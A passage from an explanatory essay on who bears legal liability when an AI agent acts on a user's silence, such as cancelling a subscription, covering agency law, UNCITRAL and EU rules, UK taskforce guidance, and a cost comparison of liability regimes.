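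Agency law also covers silence after the fact. If an agent does something without authority, the principal can *ratify* it, which makes it binding as though they had authorised it from the start. Failing to object can amount to ratification, but generally only if the principal knows the material facts. By analogy, a user may have accepted her agent's cancellation of a service if she read about it and said nothing for six months, but not if she never noticed it.

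Desai and Riedl think agency law shouldn't be applied directly to software. They would use it as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Part of their solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. For example, a merchant's API could reject any cancellation without the account holder's confirmation, even if the agent had predicted with high confidence that she wanted it.

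### Who is bound by the transaction

A court can tell the merchant whether the cancellation counts without deciding whether software can be an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, covers programs that act without a person reviewing each step. It allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

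Both laws call these programs "electronic agents" but treat them as tools. The uniform act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. This could help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a merchant's website, but not a user whose own agent makes the mistake.

A newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has legal force only in countries that enact it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Under the model law, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action belongs to, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system to take it.

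To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The person doesn't need to know about each operation. By this test, the cancellation is probably attributable to the user even if she never read the message, since the agent was managing her subscriptions for her benefit.

She also can't escape merely because the result was unexpected. An optional article protects her in a narrower case, when two conditions hold:

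- She couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

Desai and Riedl mention the fear that an agent asked to order a pizza might order a thousand. A pizzeria that gets such an order from a two-bedroom flat should suspect a mistake, so under this article it couldn't hold the customer to the order. The user with the video service would probably fail the second condition, because people often cancel old plans and the merchant had no reason to think she wanted to keep hers.

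A company can be held responsible for what its software does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The UNCITRAL guide explains that attributing an action to a person does not settle that person's liability, and that users keep any claim they have against the company that provides the system. The user may therefore be unable to get her old price back from the merchant but still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats people who choose to rely on an agent separately from outsiders whom it harms. The user's partner, who loses the service without having dealt with the agent, is an outsider.

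### England's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of lawyers, judges and academics that explains how English law applies to new technology. On July 7, 2026, it published a statement on liability for AI harms that nobody caused deliberately, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but lawyers expect it to be influential because courts have decided few cases on the subject.

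The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and adds that much depends on how autonomous the system is and how closely someone supervised it, or should have. The test supports the first reply to Matthias because it depends on whether the kind of act was foreseeable, as mistaken cancellations plainly are. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for unforeseeable harms that arise when others build on their models.

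Under the rule of *contributory negligence*, a court can reduce a passive user's compensation if she was also at fault. The taskforce's examples include failing to follow warnings and failing to intervene when errors first emerged. It thinks the rule is particularly likely to apply to people using AI commercially. If a court found the user one quarter at fault for ignoring a clear warning, she would receive $150 of her $200. The rule cannot remove the company's liability entirely. It also requires fault, so it shouldn't affect someone who was in hospital and couldn't have seen the message.

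The user's loss is also purely financial, and English negligence law usually doesn't compensate such losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant from them. She would therefore do better to rely on her contract with the company. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the taskforce's finding that issuing software updates could support the view that an application's developer has assumed a duty of care. This might help the user whose default the company changed, since the company was still managing how her agent behaved long after she installed it.

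The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, has raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. This would do little for the user unless the system also had to hold money or insurance.

### The new European rules on defective products

The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. Inside Privacy explains that the directive covers AI and other software. The rules will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier.

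The EU Product Liability Directive requires each EU government to pass a law implementing it by December 9, 2026. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had draft laws and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

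Even where the new rules are in force, they won't help the user recover her $200. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but its recitals exclude purely financial loss. The result would be different if the agent cancelled a cloud storage plan that looked unused and the storage company then deleted ten years of family photos.

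The owner of the photos would have to show that the agent was defective, that is, not as safe as people are entitled to expect. She could argue that a manufacturer should foresee unanswered messages, and that an agent is therefore badly designed if it gives up someone's data because they didn't reply. Courts haven't yet decided whether a default alone can make a product defective. If the technical evidence makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the agent was defective or that the defect caused the loss.

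Under the directive, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the product was fine when it was sold if the defect came from a later update under the manufacturer's control. Under the recitals, a product that an update substantially modifies counts as new from that moment. Switching an agent that can delete things from asking first to acting unless stopped might well qualify, though lawyers could argue about what counts as substantial.

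### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act makes companies responsible, before anything goes wrong, for designing high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

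The provider has to build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company therefore can't comply just by assigning an untrained employee to click "approve".

Article 14 generally doesn't require a system to ask before it acts. A system that acts unless stopped could satisfy it if the overseer can realistically intervene in time. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer can't act on an identification until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so silence from either of them blocks the action. The law can relax this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

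These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before their duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

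The subscription agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, so its company wouldn't have these duties even after 2027. The user doesn't have them either, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes.

### Terms that put everything on the user

Suppose the agent's terms of service include the sentence "You are responsible for all actions the agent takes on your account." This might mean that the user is bound by the agent's dealings with merchants, which would often be true anyway. Companies have good reason to want this, since merchants won't deal with an agent whose user can disown any purchase she regrets. But the sentence might instead mean that the user can't claim anything from the company when the agent makes a mistake, which would free the company from responsibility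 for a default it chose.

The law limits how far a company can use a contract to avoid liability. Under the new directive, European companies can't exclude or limit their liability for defective software by contract, as Reed Smith points out. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. American law generally gives companies more freedom, though courts can refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms. A contract between the user and the company can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, such as the user's partner.

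Terms can protect a company in practice even where users have a good claim. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, providers often cap what they will pay, require private arbitration instead of court, and bar class actions. In the earlier example with a million users, 14,000 people lost $200 each, or $2.8 million in total. Few people would bring a claim over $200. If one in fifty did so successfully, the company would pay $56,000 and have little reason to change the default.

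### How liability affects the choice of default

Liability rules influence which default a company chooses and who pays for mistakes. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for every mistaken cancellation, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *shared liability*, the company and the user each pay part of the loss.

We can compare these rules using the same million users. The company can ask everyone before acting, act for everyone unless they object, or use the personalised default, which asks people who seem to have an old price and acts for the rest unless they object. Suppose the personalised default costs $1 million to build and the company earns $2 from each cancellation. The table shows the company's profit from the 700,000 silent users under each rule, assuming everyone with a valid claim gets paid.

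| Liability rule | Ask everyone first | Act unless stopped for everyone | Personalised default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $1.40 million | $0.16 million |
| Company pays half of each loss | $0 | $0 | −$0.12 million |
| Strict liability | $0 | −$1.40 million | −$0.40 million |
| Negligence, with the personalised default as reasonable care | $0 | −$1.40 million | $0.16 million |
| *Total gain to users and the company* | *$0* | *$3.50 million* | *$4.11 million* |

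The personalised default produces the largest total gain, but with no liability the company makes the most money by acting on everyone's silence. Under strict liability it goes back to asking everyone first, because it would pay for all the harm while receiving only a fifth of the benefit. Users would keep paying for subscriptions they don't want. Negligence is the only rule in the table that leads the company to build the personalised default.

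It does so because the court in this example knows what reasonable care requires. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The personalised default costs $1 million to build and leaves 63,000 more people with an unwanted $10 charge, for a total of $1.63 million. It prevents $2.24 million in losses, so a company that didn't use it would be careless. But a court could easily miss this if only the company knew that such a default was possible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) similarly argues that high-risk and general-purpose AI should be subject to strict liability because judges will probably know less about the technology and its risks than the developers do.

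Strict liability gives a better result if the company can raise its price. At $3 per cancellation, the personalised default would earn it about $180,000 after paying every claim, while acting on everyone's silence would still lose $700,000. The extra dollar from each user with a cancelled subscription works like an insurance premium, and the 2,800 who would have lost $200 get their money back. Under negligence they get nothing, because the company took reasonable care.

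Full compensation gives users less reason to correct mistakes themselves. The figure of 2,800 holds only if four in five people with a mistaken cancellation undo it. If nobody did, 14,000 people would claim $200 each, and the company would lose about $2 million even at the higher price.

Shared liability can deal with this if compensation is reduced only for users who knew about the mistake and could easily have undone it, much as contributory negligence does. Users who were absent would still receive the full amount. Splitting every loss in a fixed proportion would not lead the company to build the personalised default at $2 per cancellation. Any share large enough to make that default better for the company than acting on everyone's silence would also make it worse than asking everyone first.

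Under all of these rules, a company can be liable for mistaken cancellations, but it usually owes nothing for unwanted charges unless it promised to stop them. If it asks first and hears nothing, 630,000 people lose $10 each to charges they didn't want, usually with no claim against the company. This difference pushes companies towards asking first, which is sensible when the action could delete someone's photos but can leave users worse off when the action is easy to reverse.

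If users who knew about a mistake receive less compensation, someone has to prove what they knew. The company can do this more easily than the user, because it designed the notice and keeps the delivery records. If it had to pay in full whenever it couldn't show that the user had seen the notice, it would have a reason to send notices that people read and answer.
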